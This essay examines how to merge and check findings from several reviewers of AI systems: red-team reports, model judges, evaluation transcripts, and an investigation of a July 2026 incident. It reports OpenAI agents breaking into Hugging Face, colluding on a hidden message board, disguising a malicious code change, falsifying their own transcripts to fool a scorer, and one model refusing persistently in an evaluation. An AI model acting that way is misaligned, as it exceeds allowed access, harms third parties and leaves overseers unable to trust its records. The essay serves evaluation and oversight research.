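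Suppose the 28 single-witness entries in the running example were red-team findings. Of these, 19 are real failures that each occur in 10 per cent of attempts, and nine are mistakes that never recur. Repeating each finding five times would take 140 attempts and confirm only about eight of the 19. Repeating each 29 times would confirm about 18 but take 812 attempts. Ending the repeats for each finding as soon as it recurs would save nearly half of those 812 attempts, but the developer would have only a rough idea of how common each failure is.

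#### What repetition can and can't settle

A finding that doesn't recur may still be true. A saved transcript shows what the model wrote on that occasion, a kind of record that an attaché describing a missile from memory doesn't have. Unless someone finds a fault in the test, the editor can keep the entry with the remark "seen once, not repeated in 29 attempts". The remark should also give the model version used in each test, since the developer may have changed the model between them.

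A recurring finding can still be false. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks meant to extract personal information. They checked some of the addresses the model had produced, and these appeared to be invented. Repeating such an attack would produce more addresses but wouldn't show that the model had leaked real ones, so someone also has to check the content.

A fault in the test software can recur every time too. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, the two agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the hacking tasks they failed. Such a fault could have caused the false item that A, B and C all reported. If so, the item would keep appearing whenever the test was repeated on the same software, so whoever repeats a finding should, if possible, use a setup that someone else built.

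Readers also need to know the number of attempts to interpret a phrase such as "at least once". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model from September 2026, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one set at least once and had an average success rate of 59 per cent in another. These figures measure different things. A failure that occurs in 10 per cent of attempts has a 41 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five attempts, and will almost always appear at least once in 50.

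### From a tester's log to a system card

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, tests and risks. By the time a finding appears there, several people have handled it. The finding below is invented, but it is based on a type of test in the institutes' exercise in which an ordinary request involves sensitive information.

| Stage | What the record contains |
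|---|---|
| Tester's log | A: "Asked the agent to publish the draft messages in a file. It published one that contained a password." Transcript and model version attached |
| Duplicate removal | Grouped with a finding by B, in which the agent published a bank account number |
| Reproduction | A's version failed in 6 of 30 attempts, B's in 1 of 30 |
| Severity | Two reviewers rated it high and one medium |
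| System card | "The agent sometimes published sensitive information." |

Grouping the two findings is reasonable if they have the same cause, but the merged record should keep each version separate. If the developer trains the model to recognise passwords and then repeats only A's test, the failure will seem to be fixed, although the agent may still publish account numbers. Reproducing only A's version would also make the whole group appear to fail in 20 per cent of attempts, although B's version failed in about 3 per cent.

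The sentence in the card is true, but it leaves out how often the failure occurred, how many testers found it, and that one reviewer thought it less serious.

Developers have sometimes published the number of testers. OpenAI, for example, stated in the system card for its 2024 model GPT-4o that 65 red-teamers had worked on the final candidate models. This number is useful, but readers also need to know how the work was divided, because effort can be uneven, as it was in Ganguli's team.

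In its card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model resists jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this on offline tests and on internal and external testing and remediation. Its summary of this work doesn't give the number of testers or findings, or mention disagreements or dropped findings. A reader of the summary alone can't tell whether OpenAI left out a failure because it had been fixed, because nobody could reproduce it, or because reviewers thought it harmless.

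A developer could supply most of this in three sentences without describing any attack: "Testers reported 54 distinct failures. We reproduced 43, and the other 11 did not recur in 30 attempts each. We have fixed 35 of the 43."

#### Old findings as new tests

OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks found in earlier testing no longer work on Astra. Such regression tests let one tester's finding help protect later models, but they can make a new model look better than it should in a comparison. In its half of the 2025 exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) took prompts that human red-teamers had found while working with particular OpenAI models and ran them unchanged on other models. It warned that the comparison was uneven because the other models might have weaknesses that these prompts didn't test. For this reason, OpenAI had expected Anthropic's models to do very well, and they did.

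The same caution applies when a developer compares its own models. In a safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and human red-teaming. If people collected those requests because Sol or an earlier model had failed on them, the test covers the older models' known weaknesses but not any that are new in Astra. Testing both models with new attacks would be fairer. OpenAI did run new rounds of automated red-teaming on Astra.

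### Reviewers who disagree about harm

Repeating a test can show that a model gives a certain answer, but people still have to decide whether the answer is harmful. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rate, from 0 to 4, how successful the attacker was at making the model say something bad. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

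Kappa was 0.32 when the attacker's rating was included. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. If each reviewer had called 35 per cent of the attacks successful, as the attackers did on average, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 80 per cent of transcripts, compared with 55 per cent by chance. The attacker's rating is therefore worth recording separately from the reviewers' ratings.

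Part of the disagreement comes from how "harmful" is defined, or whether it is defined at all. Ganguli and colleagues did not define it for their testers because they considered it complex and subjective. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. Only five developed their own, and most of the others relied on earlier work or on the software that judged the answers.

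#### Eight judges of the same answers

Wan and colleagues then used eight automated judges to assess the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two models under the same attack. One of the researchers also labelled them all by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks.

| | Answers |
|---|---|
| All eight judges saw no successful attack | 918 |
| The judges disagreed | 112 |
| All eight judges saw a successful attack | 10 |

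The judges agreed on 89 per cent of the answers, mostly because nearly all the attacks had plainly failed. But 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher counted as successful were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. Keeping only the answers that all eight judges flagged would have preserved at most nine of the 48. Keeping every answer that any judge flagged would have preserved at least 39, but also at least 74 that the researcher did not count. These labels come from one person, and someone else might have counted different answers as successful.

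Two judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable to the attack. One missed many answers containing misinformation, most of them from the second model, which made the first model look worse. The other flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs or weapons, which made the second model look worse because it had more of them. By the researcher's labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2 per cent of requests to one model and 5.0 per cent to the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

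The judges did agree on large differences. All eight found a second type of attack far more successful than the first. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tested models that look up documents before answering, similarly found only moderate agreement between automated judges, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 for two of the pairs, but the general trends were mostly the same across judges. An automated judge may therefore be good enough to show that one model is much safer than another, but a developer deciding whether to drop a particular finding should have people read it.

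Reviewers also differ in what they can check. Wan and colleagues note that a programmer can tell whether code would work but may believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Ganguli and colleagues had the same problem with answers about chemistry and weapons, because they didn't know whether their reviewers had the necessary knowledge. A severity rating should therefore come with a note of the reviewer's expertise, and reviewers need an "I can't judge this" option.

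#### What an average or a majority hides

Expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three experts who rated AI answers on mental health. Rater A gave higher scores than Rater C in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower ones in 15 per cent. A gave 170 answers a 4 for their handling of boundaries, and C gave 163 of them a 2.

The average would be 3, which neither expert believed. More raters like A would move the average towards 4, and more like C would move it towards 2, so the result depends on who sits on the panel. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measures how harmful people find something separately from how far they agree. It found that people's education, their experience of toxic content and the subject of the request helped to explain who disagreed.

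A majority vote can remove a concern. If one person in five would find an answer seriously harmful, and the developer picks three reviewers at random, the chance that at least two of them share the concern is about 10 per cent. In about half of such panels nobody would raise it, so keeping minority ratings helps only if the panel includes people who hold them.

The people in the minority may also be the most likely to suffer the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites findings that men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, and warns that a majority label can misrepresent the harm to those most exposed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares what different demographic groups considered unsafe with the majority's labels. The labels matched the views of larger groups, such as white people and graduates, better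 than those of smaller groups.

How much majority voting distorts red-team reports is less certain. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied how people distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and it extends its findings to AI safety labels only as a hypothesis. With three raters per post, the study could not determine whether a dissenting rater had a different standard or had misread the post. Asking each reviewer for a one-line reason would often settle this. A reviewer who writes "the model gave a working link" when it gave none has made a mistake, while one who writes "this would frighten a patient" is making a judgment that a vote can't show to be wrong.

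### What a flaw report should contain

Ganguli and colleagues complained that researchers had no shared rules for releasing red-team findings, and that most organisations had strong reasons to keep them private. The team decided largely alone whether to release its own collection of attacks, which others could use to build safer systems but also to train a more harmful model. They published it after filtering out possible personal information.

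A standard flaw report, which every tester fills in for every finding, would make merging and release easier. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, and report the version, instructions and cutoff of any automated judge. Together with the problems described above, this suggests the following fields:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and available tools | Someone else can recreate the conditions |
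| Exact input and full transcript | Someone else can repeat the test and check the content |
| Number of attempts and failures | Readers can estimate how common the failure is |
| Where the idea came from | The editor can see whether two testers copied the same published attack |
| Criterion for harm, with each reviewer's rating and reason | Disagreement stays visible |
| Status, such as fixed, not reproduced or disputed | Nobody has to guess why a finding is missing from the system card |
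| Who may read the exact input | The developer can publish the rest without spreading the attack |

The cutoff for counting an attack as successful can matter as much as the judge. Using the same answers and scores, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6 per cent when they counted scores of 3 or more out of 5, and 1.3 per cent when they counted only the top score.

### One common report or two separate ones

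Teams from different organisations can merge their findings into one report, as the institutes did in their joint exercise, or publish them side by side, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

| | Joint exercise of the institutes | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | One common report | Two reports on the same day |
| Models | Identified only by letters | Named |
| Tests | Shared tasks, split between teams | Each company's own tests |
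| Main purpose | To improve testing methods | To find weaknesses in each other's models |

#### The institutes' joint exercise

The nine participants were the European Commission and institutes or government offices from Britain, France, Canada, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models judged the results, and people at the institutes labelled each result a pass or a fail. The organisers kept the model judges' verdicts off the main labelling sheet to avoid influencing the human labellers, a precaution adopted after an earlier exercise.

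The common report shows how often model judges differ from people on the same material. According to UK AISI, one judge disagreed with the human labels in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. The model judges were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, people counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some model judges counted it as a pass.

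The institutes' disagreements with each other are harder to see. Seah and colleagues report that one person sometimes saw harm where another saw none, and that some labellers readily chose "not applicable" while others forced a pass or a fail. They give examples of the disputed questions, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. But they describe these disputes only in general terms when discussing the exercise's limitations, and don't say how often they arose or which institute took which side.

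This matters for the comparison of languages, because different institutes labelled different languages. The first agent passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language. Some of that range may reflect differences in how strict the institutes were, and Seah and colleagues mention subjectivity and labelling errors as possible causes. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English labels. Having two institutes label a sample in every language would have shown how much of the variation came from the labellers.

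The letters also make mistakes harder to notice. In the full report, Seah and colleagues write that Model E did worse on the hacking tasks when the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and that Model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary swaps the two models. Readers who knew the models' names might have noticed the error, and could also have repeated the tests or asked the developer whether it had fixed the failures.

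#### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Both had switched off some safeguards outside the models to allow the tests. Bowman and colleagues (Anthropic) and OpenAI both warned against exact numerical comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models better. OpenAI advised readers to read both reports.

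The two reports seem to conflict about which company's models refuse too often. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 refused inappropriately most often, about 4 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of whether models make up facts, while o3 refused less often and gave more wrong answers.

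Both findings can be true. Anthropic's figures come from long simulated conversations about extreme situations, and OpenAI's come from factual questions that the models had to answer without looking anything up. An editor who merged them into a single refusal rate would have lost the most useful finding, that each model is cautious about different things.

Separate reports also let a reader see how each company's methods affected its results. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI's automated grader at first made the Claude models look weaker than o3 against one set of jailbreaks. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap arose because the grader had often marked polite redirections as failures. Bowman and colleagues advised treating their blackmail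 tests and similar scenarios as "existence proofs", which show that a behaviour can occur but not how the models rank.

However, readers have to match the findings themselves, because the companies didn't produce a joint list of the failures that both had found, or that one company had looked for and not found. A short shared index to the original reports would have been enough.

The companies also showed each other their results before publishing, to avoid serious misunderstandings. Each could then correct mistakes but also ask for milder wording, and a reader can't tell whether they did either. Each company could have left a dated copy of its findings with a third party before the exchange, as the observers of an event do with their first accounts.

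## Merging reviews of AI evaluation runs

An evaluation run is one attempt by an AI model at a test task. Unlike a parade watched by an attaché, the run leaves a transcript that a new reviewer can read in full a year later, and that reviewer may find something every earlier one missed. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions such a case in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that error messages showed the agents a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that the task was a test.

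Reviewers can also settle many disputes by checking the transcript. If one reviewer writes that an agent deleted a file and another writes that it only moved the file, a third can look up the command. Letting reviewers talk to each other is also less risky because they don't have to rely on memory. But hearing a colleague's verdict may still affect how a reviewer reads the same lines, so separate first readings remain useful.

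But there is often too much to read, parts of the transcript may be missing, and an agent with enough access can alter it. The UK AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts for one study, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Ten readers could split the work and finish in about eleven weeks, but with only one reader per transcript, there would be no overlap from which to estimate how much they had missed.

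### What the UK institute found in 6,390 transcripts

In the UK institute's study, nine models from two developers each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once. To find out whether such figures reflected the models' real abilities, the institute's researchers examined the transcripts in several ways.

| Method | Transcripts covered | Main finding |
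|---|---|---|
| People reading | A sample of failed attempts at ten tasks | Some models refused, and others gave up or repeated themselves |
| Counting messages and tool use | All 6,390 | One model refused to work in at least 30% of its attempts |
| Labelling by another AI model | A subset | Three models often declared tasks unsolvable or asked for help |

The worst problem was with a model the institute called B4. About 30 per cent of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of its messages in those were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals in the answer-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve tasks it hadn't attempted.

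Reading and counting depended on each other. People noticed the refusals while reading, and counting then showed how common they were. A fault that did not appear in the sample and that nobody thought to count would probably have gone unnoticed.

The institute also acknowledged that it had only spot-checked the AI model's labels. The model read one message at a time, which gave more reliable labels than reading whole transcripts but made it hard to detect behaviour that develops over many messages. Asking one question about each of 90 long transcripts cost about £30. At that rate, asking it about all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100, so checking the answers was probably a bigger obstacle than their cost.

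A short summary of the study, the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, seems to omit the study's most serious finding. It mentions one agent that refused in 10 per cent of its attempts and another that triggered the developer's policy warning in 30 per cent, but in the full study both figures belong to the same model, B5. The summary leaves out the refusals of another model, B4, so someone who read only the summary would not know that B4's results were unusable for about a third of its attempts.

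### From stored logs to a tested scanner

Dubois and colleagues, from the UK institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and five other organisations, combined their working practices into one procedure for building a scanner. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts, such as a simple keyword search or a model reviewer. They illustrate the procedure with a hacking test on which the agents did unexpectedly badly.

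1. State the purpose of the analysis and find out how the test worked, including the instructions, tools and limits the agent had.
2. Put the logs into a searchable database, in a consistent format and without personal information. Decide what to do with incomplete runs.
3. Read some transcripts, including failures on easy tasks and suspiciously quick successes.
4. Turn the general question into signs that a scanner can look for. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did the agent refuse, openly or by avoiding the task?"
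5. Build the scanner. Define every label, give examples, and make a model reviewer cite the lines that support its answer. Start with a few transcripts.
6. Compare the scanner's labels with labels from people who haven't seen its answers. Include transcripts that the scanner did not flag.
7. Use the results, either to fix the test or for statistical analysis.

Reading transcripts before building a reviewer helps researchers learn what it should detect. In the example, the researchers first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which found some refusals. When they read transcripts, they discovered that agents also refused in other words. They then wrote instructions for a model reviewer with four labels, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal.

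The second step can remove evidence. In the example, the researchers excluded all incomplete runs, which is sensible if they only want to compare scores. But some runs may be incomplete because the agent damaged the computer it was working on, and those are the runs a safety reviewer most needs to see. The database should at least record how many runs were excluded and why.

#### What the comparison with people can show

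Dubois and colleagues compared the scanner with human labels on 400 samples and found that the two agreed on which of four labels to apply 99.0 per cent of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence but credits the result to Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model achieved it. One researcher supplied all the human labels, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective. After reviewing the results, the team widened one definition and compared the scanner with the same labels again. A scanner adjusted in this way will tend to do better on those samples than on new transcripts, so it is safer to reserve some labelled transcripts for a final test.

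A highly accurate scanner can also give a large share of false warnings when the behaviour is rare. Suppose agents refuse in ten of 1,000 runs, and the scanner correctly classifies 99 per cent of refusals and 99 per cent of other runs. It will find nearly all ten refusals but also flag about ten runs without a refusal, so about half of its warnings will be false.

Checking only the flagged runs doesn't show how many refusals the scanner missed. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 runs as refusals and a person confirms 45, so 90 per cent of the flags are correct. The person then reads a random 100 of the other 950 runs and finds two refusals, which suggests about 19 among all 950. The scanner has therefore found 45 of about 64 refusals, or roughly 70 per cent.

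### Three model reviewers looking for cheating

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI describes how it used AI models to check whether agents had solved test tasks in ways the designers did not intend, for example by looking up the answer. Three different models read each transcript, together with the intended solution, the original score and a list of known kinds of cheating. They could label anything not on the list "other". For each suspicion, a model gave a reason, the numbers of the relevant messages and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

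An average like this can hide a choice about whether to keep findings that only one reviewer made. Those findings are more likely to be dropped if a reviewer that flags nothing counts as 0 than if it is left out of the calculation.

| Confidence of the three reviewers | Average if no flag counts as 0 | Average if no flag is left out |
|---|---|---|
| 10, no flag, no flag | 3.3 (dropped) | 10 (kept) |
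| 7, 7, no flag | 4.7 (dropped) | 7 (kept) |
| 8, 8, no flag | 5.3 (kept) | 8 (kept) |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 (kept) | 5 (kept) |

Counting a reviewer who raised no flag as 0 works like a strict majority rule, and leaving that reviewer out works almost like the union rule. Using zeros keeps a suspicion that three reviewers hold weakly but drops one that a single reviewer is certain of, even if that reviewer has cited the message in which the agent copied the answer.

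Because reviewers cite messages, a better rule is for a person to keep every case that any reviewer flagged with high confidence and read the few lines that reviewer cited. This takes only a minute or two per case.

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that the centre contributed several of its practices to the seven-step procedure. Agreement between the two on, for instance, an "other" category and cited messages is therefore weak evidence that these practices work. Dubois and colleagues write that much of the knowledge in this field comes from informal experiments, and that nobody has systematically established which methods work best.

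### Why several model reviewers can amount to few

Three copies of one model are poor substitutes for three observers, because a passage that misleads one copy will usually mislead the others. Using different models helps, but their errors can still be related because developers train them on much of the same public text and an evaluator usually gives them all the same instructions. If those instructions define cheating too narrowly, every reviewer will overlook the same cases.

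Dubois and colleagues also warn that model reviewers sometimes favour their own answers or those of similar models, citing studies that include *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (2025). They give no general figure for this bias because it varies between datasets, and they advise evaluators to measure it in their own data.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates. In the government institutes' joint exercise, for example, the two model judges differed from the human labels in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. If the human labels were correct and the judges' mistakes were unrelated, both judges would be wrong in only about 6 per cent of cases, and the second could expose nearly three quarters of the first one's mistakes. If the second judge repeated all of the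 first one's mistakes, both would be wrong in 23 per cent of cases, and the second would expose none of them.

To find out which is closer to the truth, an evaluator has to record the reviewers' mistakes case by case. Suppose careful human readers have found 50 incidents in a set of transcripts, and each model reviewer misses 20 of them. The table uses the formula for observers with related errors to show how the effective number of reviewers depends on how many incidents any two reviewers both miss.

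| Incidents that any two reviewers both miss | Correlation between their errors | Effective number, of 2 reviewers | Effective number, of 3 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, adding a third reviewer is hardly worthwhile. The evaluator would do better to find out what the 16 incidents have in common and change the instructions or the method.

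Adding a different kind of check often helps more than adding another model. The UK institute could detect B4's refusals by measuring transcript length, which doesn't depend on any model's judgment. But checks can share faults too. The UK institute and CAISI run tests on the same open-source software, Inspect, so if Inspect failed to record some kind of action, neither would see it in the transcripts.

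### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August.

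METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually large pooled report. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had used the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

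Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, units of text usually a little shorter than a word. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than thirty years of full-time work to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also based on Sol, and nearly all the rest were instances of an unreleased OpenAI model.

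#### Finding out which transcripts were missing

The first collections were far from complete, and the investigators could show this because the message board gave them a second record.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | By signs of the break-in | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | As before | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
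| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Added runs that contained the board's address | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

On the second visit, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find the writer's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI later found six, and its larger check led to the estimate of 30 per cent. Any number of reviewers could have read the 285 transcripts and agreed on every detail without noticing that most of the activity was missing.

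After the third visit, the analysis agents traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, linked six more to a particular agent or its program, and left one unexplained. If the collection had lacked the writers of 5 per cent of the messages, there would have been only about a 4 per cent chance of finding at most one such message in a sample of 100. METR's conclusion that the collection included the writers of well over 95 per cent of the messages is therefore reasonable, as long as the analysis agents traced the messages correctly. However, the check covers only the main board, and the agents also communicated elsewhere.

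The larger collection also changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a word in many messages referred to a project phase, but it was the name of an agent. They also learned on that visit that some of the transcripts contained falsified entries.

The usual matching problems also came up. METR used a second method, based on the transcripts, and counted about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages. It believes this is too many, partly because of duplicates but mostly because the method included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. When a model reviewer couldn't reliably tell two kinds of activity apart, the investigators merged the categories and said so. This made the result less detailed but avoided a distinction that the evidence couldn't support.

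The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a further check.

#### Mistakes by the analysis agents

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Errors like these are easy to miss in a thousand pages of analysis that nobody has time to check in full, and METR expects there are others it hasn't caught.

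The investigators had the agents search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. For three of these, including large joint projects and the avoidance of security checks, the investigators had too little time to read or use much of what the agents wrote on the final visit.

Two analysis agents can disagree and still make related errors. For example, one of OpenAI's agents had proposed a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The investigators considered this plainly malicious and deceptive, but the first analysis agent's summary did not make that clear. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case again, replied that the first may have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and the owner of the code might have done so too.

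The two analysis agents disagreed, but both were too lenient by the investigators' standard. Averaging their ratings would have given a worse result than using the first summary alone. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no specific evidence that an analysis agent had lied, but couldn't rule it out, because the same model had taken part in the attack and had cooperated with other agents in ways it recognised as unwanted.

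#### Transcripts that the agents had altered

In at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. In one, the agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". According to METR, the agents did this because they believed an automatic scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. OpenAI had not included such a check.

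All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. This is only partly reassuring, because subtle ones would be harder to find. The first search for deception missed them all. A later search for tampering found the 96 but missed some others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR argues that if agents had hidden large falsifications, it would expect to see some half-successful attempts too. This is plausible, but such attempts would also be harder to find than the obvious tests.

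The share of agents interested in tampering depends on the definition. METR's final search found 20 per cent or more, while earlier searches with looser criteria found about 50 per cent.

The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights that probably made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. Adding reviewers would not help if they all read the same altered record. They need a copy of the log, made as soon as each action happens and stored where the agents can't reach it.

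### Who controlled the text

OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. Its agreement with METR covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases with brackets.

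The report states at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This serves some of the purpose of a dissenting footnote, because the investigators could have said there that something important was missing.

OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can't see those changes. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and it admits that this affected its judgment during drafting and editing, but it stands by its main claims. Comparing the successive drafts that the investigators sent OpenAI in August would show whether the wording had softened.

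#### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work and that the investigators had not seen the report before publication. The investigators had also received their transcripts from OpenAI and asked its researchers questions. Where the two reports agree, they therefore do not count as two independent sources.

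Hugging Face had its own records. It counted about 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR found the same date in the transcripts. This agreement is stronger evidence than another report based on OpenAI's files would be, because the transcripts and Hugging Face's records come from different companies.

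Before METR's report came out, The Decoder wrote, as OpenAI had, that the attack was meant to steal test answers. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they had already found a way to produce the answers. News articles that only repeated OpenAI's early explanation would have been another case of circular reporting.

A summary can also leave out important limitations that the report describes. Greenblatt's summary covers the scope of the work and mentions that Sol took part in the attack, but it omits that the investigators had left most of the reading to Sol. METR had devoted several pages to that problem.

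#### What one investigator added

Cotra also published a personal post about what had surprised her. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, and she too had thought they wanted the answers. Such a record helps readers see which findings went against an investigator's expectations.

She then went much further than the joint report. She wrote that, compared with known cases of AI models cheating six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She also thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company.

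These forecasts were outside the seven questions, and they depend on assumptions about future models that no transcript from July could confirm. Publishing them separately was sensible because readers can accept the count of 1,200 agents without accepting the forecasts. But the separate post doesn't show whether Wijk and Greenblatt agree with her. If they do, readers of the joint report alone would underestimate how worried all three were. If they disagree, readers of the post might give her view too much weight because she was one of the investigators.

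#### The critics and the investigators' defence

Critics said nobody should call the investigation independent when the company under examination had limited its scope and could redact its text. They also thought three people and six days were far too few, and that using a model from the incident to review it would be unacceptable if the models really were conspiring. One argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn if they couldn't examine how the cooperation between agents had begun.

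METR had called for more access than it received. According to The Decoder, METR described in July what outside investigators would need after a serious incident.

| What METR said investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run Sol but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant ones from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
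| Searches of the training data | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |

The investigators replied to most of these points in the report itself. They wrote that, without AI help, a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time they had. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice and supplied much more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also thought it valuable for a company to bring in outsiders while it is still investigating.

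The critics are right that the investigation was not fully independent, but if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would probably have had OpenAI's account without the investigators' estimates of what was missing, the analysis agents' mistakes or the falsified transcripts. The investigation's narrow scope matters most for claims about causes and later events, and the investigators made no such claims.

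Reducing the dependence on Sol would have been fairly cheap. The $400,000 comes to about $300 per transcript, so a second reading of 50 randomly chosen transcripts might have cost around $15,000. If OpenAI didn't want to send them to a competitor, the investigators could have run a freely downloadable model from another developer on OpenAI's own computers. They could then have read the passages where the two models disagreed and a few where neither flagged a problem.
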